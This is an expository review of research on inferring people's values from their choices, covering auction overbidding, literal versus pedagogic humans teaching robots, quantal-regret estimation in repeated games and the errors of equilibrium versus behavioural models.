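Pessimism can produce exactly the same bids as risk aversion. Suppose a risk-neutral bidder believes that a winning probability of *P* is only *P*^β, and so maximises (*v* − *B*) × *P*^β. Raising this to the power 1/β gives (*v* − *B*)^(1/β) × *P* and doesn't change which bid is best. A risk-averse bidder with correct beliefs maximises the same expression if 1 − *r* = 1/β. A β of 2.5, which turns a 50% chance into 18%, therefore produces the same bids as an *r* of 0.6.

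Another explanation is that people are level-1 bidders who expect random bids. In this example, their best bid is half their value, so any overbidding must come from noise. The table shows what each explanation implies about someone who bids $5, ignoring noise.

| Explanation | Value of the prize | Value of a fair coin toss for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | $10 | $5 |
| Risk aversion (*r* = 0.6) | $7 | $1.77 |
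| Pessimism about winning (β = 2.5) | $7 | $5 |
| Level-1 beliefs | $10 | $5 |

Risk aversion and pessimism imply the same value for the prize but different values for the coin toss, because a pessimist who knows that the coin is fair has no reason to undervalue it. They also predict different reactions to learning the odds. If all the bidders were pessimists and learned their true chances of winning, someone who valued the prize at $7 would lower their bid from $5 to $3.50. An analyst who still assumed risk aversion would conclude that the prize was now worth $4.90 to that bidder.

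Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, compared several explanations for overbidding, using quantal response to describe the noise in each. People overbid more often in the treatment where overbidding cost them less, as we would expect if they make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. A model with noise and risk aversion matched the bids very closely. Replacing risk aversion with distorted probabilities fitted essentially as well, but assuming that people enjoy winning for its own sake fitted significantly worse.

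In *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, Armantier and Treich (2006) tried to separate the two leading explanations by repeating the auction and also asking people how likely they were to win with various bids. The prize was worth between $0 and $11, and 80 people played 15 rounds each. In each round, whoever in a pair made the more accurate prediction won $4.

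Without feedback on their predictions, people greatly underestimated their chances of winning. They thought a $3 bid would win 20% of the time and a $5 bid 45% of the time, when the true figures were 47% and 74%. In the formula above, these beliefs correspond to β values of 2.2 and 2.7, close to the 2.5 that looks like an *r* of 0.6. On average, people bid only slightly more than was best given their stated beliefs.

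Half the participants received feedback on their predictions after each round. They learned to predict their chances accurately, and then lowered their bids. In the last three rounds, they bid an average of $5.29 for an $11 prize, compared with $6.57 in the other group and $5 in equilibrium. They exactly followed the equilibrium strategy 42% of the time, compared with 4% without feedback. After allowing for stated beliefs and differences between people, Armantier and Treich estimated *r* to be 0.2 instead of 0.6.

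This is strong evidence for pessimism because beliefs changed before bids did. But the feedback listed the true chance of winning for several bids, so it may also have made the best bid easier to work out. Kirchkamp and Reiß also observed beliefs and bids separately, but reached the opposite conclusion. In their auctions, people overbid because they didn't choose the best reply to what they expected, and their wrong expectations, if anything, explained underbidding.

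In *Level-k Auctions*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) reanalysed the data of Goeree and colleagues with a level-k model, which can explain overbidding. For a bidder with an $11 prize whose opponent follows the equilibrium strategy, the best bid is $5, and bidding $6 costs 50 cents on average. A level-1 bidder who thinks the opponent is equally likely to bid any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $11 also thinks $5 is best, but believes that bidding $6 costs only 4 cents and that bidding $4 costs about 13. If people make mistakes more often when they think those mistakes cost less, this bidder will often bid too high.

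The level-k model fitted the bids better than QRE did. When it assigned everyone the same precision, it classified 99% of bidders as level 1 and estimated a precision of 8.7, compared with 3.1 under QRE. Changing the assumption about bidders' beliefs nearly tripled the estimated precision, so an analyst who gets that assumption wrong and reuses the estimate in another setting will carry the error over.

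This comparison doesn't rule out risk aversion, because Crawford and Iriberri deliberately left it out of both models. Level-k also has trouble explaining overbidding in the most common experiments, where all values in a range are equally likely, because its predicted bids there coincide with the equilibrium. Crawford and Iriberri also cite an experiment by Dorsey and Razzolini in which people chose between lotteries that copied the incentives of an auction. People still overbid, though less than in real auctions, so some overbidding occurs even when there is no opponent to misjudge.

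None of this shows which model would best recover the bidders' values. Chui and colleagues point out that Goeree and colleagues, like Crawford and Iriberri, took the values as known and estimated only how people behave.

### People who know that the AI is learning

People may also choose their responses to influence what the AI learns about them. Suppose the person in the booking example suspects that the service will grant more slots to people who request them often, and so treats each request as worth an extra $1. Their log-odds become λ(*xv* + 1 − 4), and a service that ignores this motive infers *v* + 1/*x*, which is $12 when *v* = $10 and *x* = 0.5. If the service allows for the motive but the person doesn't have it, the service infers $8.

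The driver who turns down worthwhile jobs to get better offers is misleading the platform for personal gain. Other people want the AI to learn correctly and make an effort to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) is about this cooperative case. A literal person does what is best for them, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform a robot watching them. The robot can interpret a person's actions by assuming the person is either literal or pedagogic.

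For example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially considers both answers equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. If it expects literal behaviour, it lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one in three. If it expects teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is wrong if the person was literal and grass is allowed.

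These types form a hierarchy much like the one in level-k reasoning. The literal robot best-responds to the literal person, the pedagogic person responds to the literal robot, and the pedagogic robot best-responds to the pedagogic person. Milli and Dragan prove that the types' results always have the following order.

| Pair, from best to worst | Why it does at least as well as the next pair |
|---|---|
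| Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot | This robot best-responds to teaching |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | Teaching helps this robot at least as much as acting literally |
| Literal person, literal robot | This robot best-responds to literal behaviour |
| Literal person, pedagogic robot | – |

The robot is wrong about the person in both the second and fourth pairs, but the literal robot's mistake is never the worse of the two. The proof requires only that the person and the robot want the same result and that the person's teaching doesn't make that result worse, so it doesn't cover shoppers or drivers whose interests conflict with the AI's.

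Milli and Dragan tested the idea on existing data from 60 people who moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or lose the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robot had to infer which colours were safe.

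As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

One reason is that real teachers vary, and the literal model described 30% of them better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but using it didn't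 improve the robot's inferences.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example. Suppose we observe nine actions by two types of people.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model gives the exact frequencies for each type. A rival model has the correct frequencies for type A but swaps type B's, so that B takes action 2 two-thirds of the time. Given people's true types, the observed actions are four times as probable under the accurate model. But only action 2 leaves doubt about a person's type. If the analyst thinks the types are equally common, someone who takes action 2 is equally likely to be A or B under the accurate model, but twice as likely to be B under the rival. Two of the three people who took action 2 were type B, so the rival gives the true types a higher joint probability, 0.148 against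 0.125.

The rival model does better because its mistake offsets the analyst's mistaken assumption that type B accounts for half of the actions. Type B accounts for six of the nine. If the analyst knew this, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the rival 0.128. Better prediction can therefore lead to worse inference when something else in the analysis is wrong, which is probably common with real people.

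### Inferring values and reasoning together

An analyst can try to infer how people reason from the same behaviour, instead of assuming it. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) did this for drivers merging into traffic. A driver who slows down may care a lot about safety, or may just expect the other driver not to give way, so the method has to distinguish differences in values from differences in beliefs.

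It uses quantal level-k, in which level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects. The values to infer are the weights each driver puts on progress, comfort and safety. Starting from trial weights, the algorithm works out how a driver at each level would probably act. It compares this with what each driver did at half-second intervals, and updates the probability that the driver is at each level. It then adjusts the weights to make the observed driving more probable, and repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

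Tian and colleagues applied this to 30 real interactions and tested the results on 15 others. They compared it with a method that assumes everyone is at level 1 and another that assigns one driver to lead and the other to follow.

| Assumption | Correct predictions of who yields | Inferred values of the driver already in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 93% | Mainly progress and comfort |
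| Everyone at level 1 | 73% | Mainly safety and comfort |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | Sometimes safety, sometimes progress |

The last method's answer depended on the random weights it started from. The same driving made drivers look cautious or impatient, depending on how the analyst assumed they reasoned. Tian and colleagues find their own weights plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. That intuition is reasonable, but nobody knows these drivers' true values. Their method recovered the true weights well in simulations, but the simulated drivers followed the model that the method assumes.

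The better predictions suggest that drivers differ in how they reason, although the percentages are rough because they come from only 15 test interactions. Better predictions can't confirm the weights, since a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong value. The method also assumes that each driver stays at one level throughout an interaction, but Tian and colleagues noticed that some drivers seemed to compete at the start, each trying to out-think the other, before settling into a pattern.

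## How large are the errors when people play the same game many times?

Researchers can check inferred payoffs in laboratory games, whereas nobody could check the values that Tian and colleagues inferred for their drivers. Several researchers have done this with games that people played dozens or hundreds of times with feedback. Inferring payoffs by assuming equilibrium gave the largest errors in two of the main experiments, but a version of equilibrium gave the smallest errors in a third.

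### One hidden payoff

*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) starts with one session from Selten and Chmura's experiment. A row player chooses Up or Down, and a column player chooses Left or Right. The table shows the row player's payoffs in points, with one hidden payoff called *h*.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
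| Row plays Up | *h* | 0 |
| Row plays Down | 9 | 10 |

Over 200 rounds, the column players chose Left 68% of the time and the row players chose Up 11% of the time. Down was therefore worth 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32 points on average, and Up was worth 0.68*h*.

In a Nash equilibrium, a row player who uses both actions must be indifferent between them. Setting Up's expected payoff, 0.68*h*, equal to Down's, 9.32, gives an *h* of 13.7, but the true payoff was 10. At that payoff Up was worth only 6.8 points, so the row players lost about 2.5 points on average whenever they chose it. Under the Nash method, these mistakes count as evidence that Up was as good as Down. Assuming perfect best response caused the same error in the booking example, where any mixed record was interpreted as indifference.

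Noti derives an estimate from quantal response equilibrium (QRE) instead:

log-odds of Up = λ(0.68*h* − 9.32)

The log-odds of an 11% rate are −2.09. With a precision λ of 1.05 per point, *h* comes to 10.8. Halving λ would give 7.8 and doubling it would give 12.2, so the method can improve much on Nash only with a good value of λ.

Noti also turns Selten and Chmura's other three theories into estimators. In action-sampling equilibrium, the row player recalls 12 of the column players' past moves and best-responds to them. If *h* is between 9.9 and 11, Up is the better reply only when at least 11 of the 12 moves were Left, so the predicted rate of Up is 6.5%. If *h* is exactly 11, ten Lefts make the two actions equally good, and the predicted rate rises to 13.6%. Just above 11, it jumps to 20.8%. The observed rate of 11% is closest to 13.6%, so the estimate is 11. Because the prediction moves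 in jumps, no formula gives the estimate, and the estimator has to try each candidate payoff in turn.

Payoff-sampling equilibrium works similarly, except that the player recalls six payoffs from each of their own actions and picks the action with the larger total. It gives 10.8 in this session.

Impulse balance equilibrium first halves any gain above the payoff a player can guarantee with a single action, here the 9 points from Down, so that losses weigh twice as much as gains. A row player who chose Up and met Right then feels an impulse of 9.5 towards Down, and one who chose Down and met Left feels an impulse of (*h* − 9)/2 towards Up. At these choice rates, the first case occurs in 3.5% of rounds and the second in 60.5%. The impulses balance when 0.035 × 9.5 = 0.605 × (*h* − 9)/2, which gives *h* = 10.1.

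### Quantal regret

Nisan and Noti's own method uses regret and doesn't assume any equilibrium. Regret is how much more a player would have earned per round by always choosing their best single action, with the opponents' moves unchanged. It depends on the hidden payoff *h*. If *h* were 13, the row players would have earned 9.20 points per round, and always choosing Down would have earned them 9.32, so their regret would be 0.12.

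An earlier method picks the candidate payoff with the lowest regret, which is 13 among whole numbers and 13.7 if we allow fractions. In games with two actions per player, this method always gives the same answer as Nash.

Quantal regret takes a weighted average of all the candidates instead, giving less weight to those that imply more regret:

estimate = Σ *h* exp(−λ × regret(*h*)) / Σ exp(−λ × regret(*h*))

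Here λ measures how strongly people avoid regret over the whole series of rounds, rather than how precisely they make each choice. Nisan and Noti set it to 3.

| Candidate *h* | Regret per round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Below 13.7, lowering *h* by one point adds 0.07 to regret, because the row players chose Up against Left in 7% of rounds. Above 13.7, raising *h* by one point adds 0.61, because they chose Down against Left in 61% of rounds. Values below 13.7 therefore imply less regret than values equally far above it, which pulls the average down to 10.2.

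Part of this accuracy comes from the choice of candidates. If *h* were below 9, Down would beat Up whatever the column player did, so an analyst might reasonably rule out those candidates for people who kept choosing Up. Without them, the estimate would be 11.9.

The method follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that the probability of a series of choices falls exponentially with its regret and that a normalising constant is the same for every candidate payoff. Nisan and Noti admit that this can't be read as a realistic model of behaviour. Because the formula uses average regret, another thousand rounds with the same frequencies would leave the weights unchanged, whereas a likelihood would become more and more concentrated around one value.

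In the booking example, suppose the service sees 62 requests in 100 visits at *x* = 0.5. Regret is zero if the slot is worth $8. It rises by 31 cents for each dollar below that and by 19 cents for each dollar above, so the estimate is higher than $8. Nisan and Noti suggest setting 1/λ to about 3% of a typical value in the game. If we take the $4 credit as typical, 1/λ is 12 cents and the estimate is $8.24. This upward adjustment is in the right direction but much too small, because this person makes costlier mistakes than a 1/λ of 12 cents implies.

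### Results from 108 sessions

Noti repeated this exercise for all eight payoffs in each of Selten and Chmura's 12 games, using the average play in each of 108 sessions. This gave 864 estimates per method. The root mean squared error in the table weights large errors heavily because it squares the errors before averaging them. A hit is an estimate within 3 points (about 15% of the range of payoffs) of the true payoff.

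| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Every other method clearly beat Nash. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because quantal regret's lead was statistically significant only over impulse balance, and action sampling had a smaller average error than quantal regret.

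The four behavioural methods were often very close to the truth but occasionally far off, probably partly because the QRE formula divides by how often the opponent made the relevant move. If the model misjudges the expected value of Up by half a point, the estimate of *h* is wrong by 0.7 points when the opponent plays Left 68% of the time, but by 5 points when they play it 10% of the time. Quantal regret doesn't make such large errors, because a payoff that rarely matters has little effect on regret, so the estimate stays near the middle of the range. This also makes it exactly right less often.

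The behavioural methods also used information that an observer of real people would lack. The λ of 1.05 and the sample sizes of 12 and 6 best fitted the choices in these same games, given the true payoffs. Quantal regret relied on a rule of thumb, and it still had the lowest root mean squared error when Noti chose its λ for each game by fitting the other 11. All six methods used the experiment's actual payoff range, 0 to 22. Widening the range to 40 increased every method's error and made impulse balance worse than Nash.

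Researchers found little difference in accuracy when they used these four theories to predict play. But both sampling methods were significantly better than impulse balance at inferring payoffs. Noti suggests that inference may be more sensitive than prediction to differences between the theories.

The errors also vary between games, which the averages don't show. In Nisan and Noti's version of the test, which considered only whole numbers, all the methods did very well in one game. In the hardest game, the root mean squared error was 5.9 for Nash and 4.0 for quantal regret. Only 42% of the quantal regret estimates were within 3 points.

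Nisan and Noti made larger errors when they estimated payoffs from one player's choices at a time than from a group's. The error rose from 3.41 to 4.72 for Nash and from 2.29 to 2.95 for quantal regret. A service that wants to know what one customer values has the same difficulty, even after 200 observations.

Knowing a fact about the payoffs could reduce the error as much as using a better model of the players. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. An analyst who knows this can estimate each payoff from both players' behaviour. In these games, this reduced the Nash error from 3.06 to 2.35, about the same as the quantal-regret error without this knowledge (2.33). The minimum-regret error fell the most, from 2.90 to 1.66, which was lower than the quantal-regret error with the same knowledge (1.94).

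Comparisons on simulated players are easier to run but less informative. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* tested three methods on a game in which two drivers each decide whether to go or wait. The simulated drivers followed a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. One driver's true weights on two features were 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's were 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the average error in estimating these weights.

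| Method | 500 observations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Earlier method, correlated equilibrium | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.126 |
| Noisy response to the last move | 0.155 | 0.433 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an average error of 0.15, so 500 observations were almost no use to any of the methods. The most accurate method assumed the same kind of equilibrium that had generated the data. In a traffic simulation without any signal, the two methods based on correlated equilibrium no longer matched what the drivers did, while the noisy-response model predicted 73% of their actions. That simulation had no known weights to recover.

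### Bidding for advertisements

Nisan and Noti also tested their method on data from their earlier experiment, which imitated the auctions in which search engines sell advertising space. In each of 24 sessions, five people competed for five positions on a page, where the top position had a 38% chance of a click and the bottom one had 2%. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the person. A new auction ran every second for 25 minutes, and people could change their bids at any time. The method used only the bids to infer what a click was worth to each of the 120 bidders.

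Half the sessions used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), which charges each advertiser for the clicks that the others lose because of that advertiser's presence. Under this rule, the best bid is the true value of a click, whatever anyone else does. An analyst who assumes equilibrium can therefore take a person's average bid as their value. The other half used the generalised second-price rule (GSP), which is common in practice and charges each advertiser the next-highest bid for each click. GSP has many equilibria, so Nisan and Noti tried two published methods of inferring values from the bids.

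| Method | VCG error | VCG, within 6 coins | GSP error | GSP, within 6 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 62% | 9.73 and 9.87 | 48% and 42% |
| Minimum regret | 6.26 | 63% | 8.02 | 57% |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 82% | 5.09 | 82% |

The errors are again root mean squared errors. The regret methods considered values from 1 to 60 coins. An analyst who ignored the bids and guessed the midpoint of that range, 30.5, for everyone would have an error of about 8.8 if the five possible values were equally common. Both equilibrium methods did worse than this under GSP. Quantal regret did much better, so its estimates reflected information in the bids.

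All the methods overestimated the values of the people who valued clicks least and underestimated those of the people who valued them most. A platform that relied on any of these methods would underestimate how much its advertisers' values differed.

### Equilibrium does better in first-price auctions

An analyst who assumes that bidders in a first-price auction are in equilibrium and care only about their average winnings can infer each person's value from the bids:

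*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*)/((*N* − 1)*g*(*b*))

*N* is the number of bidders, *G*(*b*) is the share of bids below *b*, and *g*(*b*) measures how densely bids cluster around *b*. The added term is the profit a bidder hopes to make. It is smaller when there are more rivals or when many bids lie close by, because lowering the bid is then more likely to lose the auction. If bids are spread evenly from zero upwards, *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*) equals *b*, so the inferred value is 1.5 times the bid with three bidders and 1.2 times the bid with six.

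Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), in *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?*, tested this approach against three others and concluded that a model with risk-averse bidders gives reasonable estimates of the bidders' values. They used an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin in which 18 business students bid for prizes worth between $0 and $30. In each auction, students submitted one bid in case there were three bidders and another in case there were six. The experimenters then posted everyone's bids and values on a blackboard.

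With three bidders, people bid about 81% of their value, while the equilibrium bid was 67%. The formula inflates the typical value by a factor of 1.5 × 0.81, or about 1.22. With six bidders, people bid about 87% when the equilibrium was 83%, so the factor is only 1.04. The choice of model matters less with more competition because, under any sensible theory, a person's value is then only slightly above their bid.

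Risk aversion reduces the added term. In the model from the previous section, where *r* measures risk aversion, we multiply the term by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 0.5, the inferred value is 1.25 times the bid with three bidders and 1.1 times the bid with six. The typical estimate is then about 1% too high with three bidders and 4% too low with six.

An earlier working paper with the same title, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), gives the size of the errors. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated share of values below each amount and the true share.

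| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, risk-averse bidders | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Equilibrium, risk-neutral bidders who differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Equilibrium, risk-neutral bidders who are alike | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Learning from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| QRE, risk-neutral bidders | 11.8 | 10.5 |

The risk-averse model did best by a wide margin, but it relied on an assumed level of risk aversion. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried to estimate risk aversion from the bids alone, two of the three runs of the experiment gave absurdly high figures, so they set *r* to 0.5 for everyone, in line with earlier experiments in which researchers knew the values. Because the model needed this assumption, the 2003 paper preferred the second model in the table, which allows some people to bid more aggressively than others.

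Pessimism about winning can produce the same bids as risk aversion, so the model's success also doesn't show that the bidders were risk-averse. When Bajari and Hortaçsu used the true values to estimate risk aversion, most people seemed much less risk-averse with six bidders than with three, which a fixed *r* can't explain.

The poor result for QRE is more surprising, because QRE with risk aversion had worked well for Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, who took the values as known. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried to infer the values as well, QRE with risk aversion fitted extremely badly, so they reported the risk-neutral version. Its estimated values ranged from $2 to $38 with three bidders and from $8 to $31 with six.

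Much of this comes from how the model defines a mistake. A student whose prize is worth $1 has almost no chance of winning against five others, so any bid up to about $10 costs them almost nothing on average. QRE predicts they will choose among those bids more or less at random. Real students with low values bid close to their value and never above it, even when a higher bid would have cost them almost nothing, so the logit formula overstates the size of their mistakes.

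*Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?* (Chernomaz and Yoshimoto, 2014) found a better way to deal with risk aversion. In the experiment, three people first bid against each other, and then two of them combined to submit a single bid against the third. Most people's values stayed the same when the auction changed. If someone's value is fixed, the change in their bid carries information about their attitude to risk, so an analyst can estimate both their value and their attitude to risk. Assuming risk neutrality inflated the estimated values here too, but with the more flexible models of risk aversion, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated values from the true ones.

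These auction tests compare whole distributions, so a model can score well while overestimating one person's value and underestimating another's. An accurate distribution is enough for setting a reserve price, but a service that wants to know what a particular customer values needs accurate individual estimates.

### What practice corrects

Equilibrium models assume that people know how others behave, so feedback should bring people's behavior closer to the models' predictions. Suppose the booking service grants 80% of requests, but the person starts out believing that it grants half. They request a slot on 62% of their first 100 visits. Then they learn the true rate and request one on 88% of the next 100, so they still make choice errors after their belief is corrected. If the service has the right precision but pools all 200 visits, the request rate is 75% and it infers a value of $7.77.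 If it discards the first 100, it infers the correct $10. A service that assumes perfect best response infers $5, the indifference point, whether or not it discards them.

Something similar happened in the advertising experiment when Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session. Under GSP, the errors of the two equilibrium methods fell from 9.7 and 9.9 to about 8, and quantal regret's error fell from 5.1 to 4.5. Under VCG, the error from using the average bid did not fall (6.46 before and 6.51 after). The best bid under VCG doesn't depend on what rivals do, so learning about them could not help. After 750 auctions, many bidders still hadn't discovered that they should bid what a click was worth to them.

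Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are less useful once people have watched their opponents play, while the sampling models suit experienced players better. As the sample grows, the sampling models' predictions approach best response to the opponents' true behaviour, but a sample of only 12 moves best fitted Selten and Chmura's data, which came from games that lasted 200 rounds. This suggests that people either forget most of what they see or make other mistakes that resemble the effects of using a small sample.

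A model can also be wrong about how people learn. In Bajari and Hortaçsu's learning model, bidders estimate their chance of winning from the bids on the blackboard so far and then best-respond. With three bidders, it had the largest error of all the models. The bids on the blackboard differed between runs, so the model predicted that later bidding would differ too, but the students didn't follow the earlier bids that closely.

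Regret-based methods don't require play to settle down, but they assume that the other side would have behaved the same way whatever the person did. Nisan and Noti point out that people who play each other repeatedly might cooperate under the threat of retaliation, which can leave them with high regret even though they are doing well. An AI that adapts creates the same problem, because these methods would misread people who request slots now in the hope of better treatment later.

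Some habits persist even after a lot of practice. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) had pairs of students act as firms that could enter or leave a market. In each period, a firm in the market could leave in exchange for a random payment, and a firm outside could pay a partly random cost to enter. Each student played 16 of these games, with partners randomly reassigned each time. The researchers then assumed equilibrium and tried to recover the payoffs from the students' entry and exit decisions. The table gives their results for the sessions in which students made only those decisions.

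| True market size | Estimated market size | Estimated loss from a rival (true value 0.60) | Estimated fixed entry cost (true value 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The estimated loss from a rival is about a third of the true figure, and the estimated entry cost is about three times the true figure. Yet the students responded sensibly to the incentives, and every comparison between treatments went in the direction that equilibrium predicts. They mainly departed from equilibrium by staying in or out of the market too often. In the medium-sized market, a firm with no rival should have stayed in 70% of the time, but students did so 87% of the time. When both firms were out, each should have entered 50% of the time, but students entered only 37% of the time. An analyst who assumes equilibrium can explain this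 reluctance to enter only by supposing that entry is expensive.

Salz and Vespa call this tendency inertia and found little sign that it faded with experience. Inertia also made the estimates unreliable for predicting what would happen in a market of a different size. In the same sessions, the average error in the predicted value of a firm ranged from 41% to 716%, depending on which market the data came from.

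Adding a fourth unknown brought the estimates much closer to the true payoffs. This was a cost that people seem to feel when they enter or leave but don't expect to feel in future. The experimenters knew they had set no such cost, so they could treat it as a quirk of behaviour. An analyst studying a real market would not know whether such a cost existed, and could not tell from the same choices whether people really disliked entering or leaving, or were mistaken about the benefits.

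## How large are the errors when people meet a game for the first time?

In most of these experiments, people had time to learn how others behave, but an AI system often has to interpret people's first responses to a new price or rule. Chui and colleagues ran the closest test, using choices from games that people saw only once. Their best model missed the true value by 5 or 6% on average. Assuming Nash equilibrium gave average errors from 20% to more than 1,000%, although the largest probably come from a failed numerical search as well as a poor theory of behaviour.

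### Adding a hidden value to a game

The researchers recruited 185 people for their main experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person played 24 games with three actions per player, against the choices of the previous participant. The payoffs were random numbers of points between 0 and 100. Participants received $1.50 plus a bonus that averaged $2.58, or about a fifth of a cent per point. (The paper gives a rate of 2 cents per point, but that would have produced bonuses of over $20.)

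The study's web page shows this example, with the participant's own payoffs:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pick 1 | 25 | 30 | 100 |
| You pick 2 | 60 | 31 | 51 |
| You pick 3 | 95 | 30 | 0 |

Participants saw only points, so these games contain no unknown value. The researchers added one afterwards. They supposed that each outcome gives a player an amount *x* of some good and a payment *p*, so that

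payoff = *vx* + *p*

They chose a true value for *v*, drew *x* at random, and set *p* so that the total matched the points on the screen. Suppose the true *v* is 20 and *x* is 4 units for the 100-point outcome. The units are worth 80 points, so the payment *p* is 20. The analyst knows *x*, *p* and people's choices, but not *v*. A candidate value of 10 would make this outcome worth 60 points and would change the other payoffs by different amounts. The analyst looks for the candidate that best explains what people chose.

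The booking example has the same form. A request gives the person *x* of a slot on average and no payment, while the credit gives them $4 and no slot.

This design let the researchers reuse the same 4,440 choices in 125 tests, so the tests are not independent. The tests covered true values of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with 25 random divisions into goods and payments for each.

For each test, the researchers jointly estimated the value and the model's behavioural parameters, such as precision. In the equilibrium models, they assumed that people respond to how often other participants chose each action, much as the booking service assumes that people know *x*. In the cognitive hierarchy model, people's expectations instead follow from assumptions about levels of reasoning.

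### The errors of each model

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, and then the share of all tests in which the estimate was within 10% of that value. Both cognitive hierarchy models include quantal response. "Payoff-sensitive" refers to quantal-linear4, a new description of level-0 behaviour in which people consider payoffs but don't predict what others will do.

| Model | True value 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | Within 10% |
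|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 288% | 64% | 29% | 20% | 12% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 10% | 50% |
| QRE, some people choose at random | 827% | 204% | 37% | 13% | 10% | 33% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 32% | 12% | 9% | 8% | 52% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level 0 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 84% |
| QRE, some people payoff-sensitive | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 70% |
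| Everyone payoff-sensitive, nobody strategic | 13% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 45% |

How level 0 was described mattered more than the choice between QRE and cognitive hierarchy. Adding payoff-sensitive people raised even the Nash model's share of accurate estimates from 12% to 69%. The model in which nobody thinks about anyone else recovered values about as well as plain QRE.

### What "Nash" means in this test

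Strict best response rules out any mistakes, so Chui and colleagues approximated it by quantal response with a precision of 100. Chui (2023) used a precision of 0.05 to make simulated choices resemble real ones in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*. The Nash model therefore assumes that people are about 2,000 times more precise.

At a precision of 100, each point by which a choice falls short of the best response makes it less probable by a factor of e^100. The log-likelihood is then almost exactly −100 times the total points people lost by not best-responding. Maximising the likelihood therefore means choosing the value that minimises this total, much like the minimum-regret method for repeated games.

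We can see the resulting bias in the booking example. Suppose the service has equal numbers of visits at *x* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5. For any candidate value between $8 and $13.33, the person makes a mistake on 38% of visits at each setting. Each mistaken request at 0.3 costs 4 − 0.3*v* dollars, and each mistaken failure to request at 0.5 costs 0.5*v* − 4 dollars. These add up to 0.2*v*, so the mistakes look least expensive at the bottom of the range, and the service infers $8 instead of $10.

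### Why are the errors so large at low values?

The size of the true value should not affect the percentage error in this design. Call the true value *V* and the largest payoff in a game *M*. The researchers drew each amount *x* as *rM*/*V*, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. Replacing *V* with a candidate *v* changes an outcome's payoff by

*x*(*v* − *V*) = *rM*(*v*/*V* − 1)

Only the ratio of the candidate to the true value matters. A candidate that is 10% too high distorts the games in the same way whether the true value is 5 or 80. If the software always found the most likely value, each model's percentage error would be about the same in every column, apart from chance.

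The errors of plain QRE and the payoff-sensitive models are roughly constant, but the other three models have much larger errors when the true value is low. The most likely explanation is the numerical search, which starts from a guess and repeatedly moves towards values that fit better. If it stops too early, it may miss by a similar number of points whatever the true value is. The average Nash error is 52 points when the true value is 5 (1,040% of the true value) and 16 points when it is 80 (20%).

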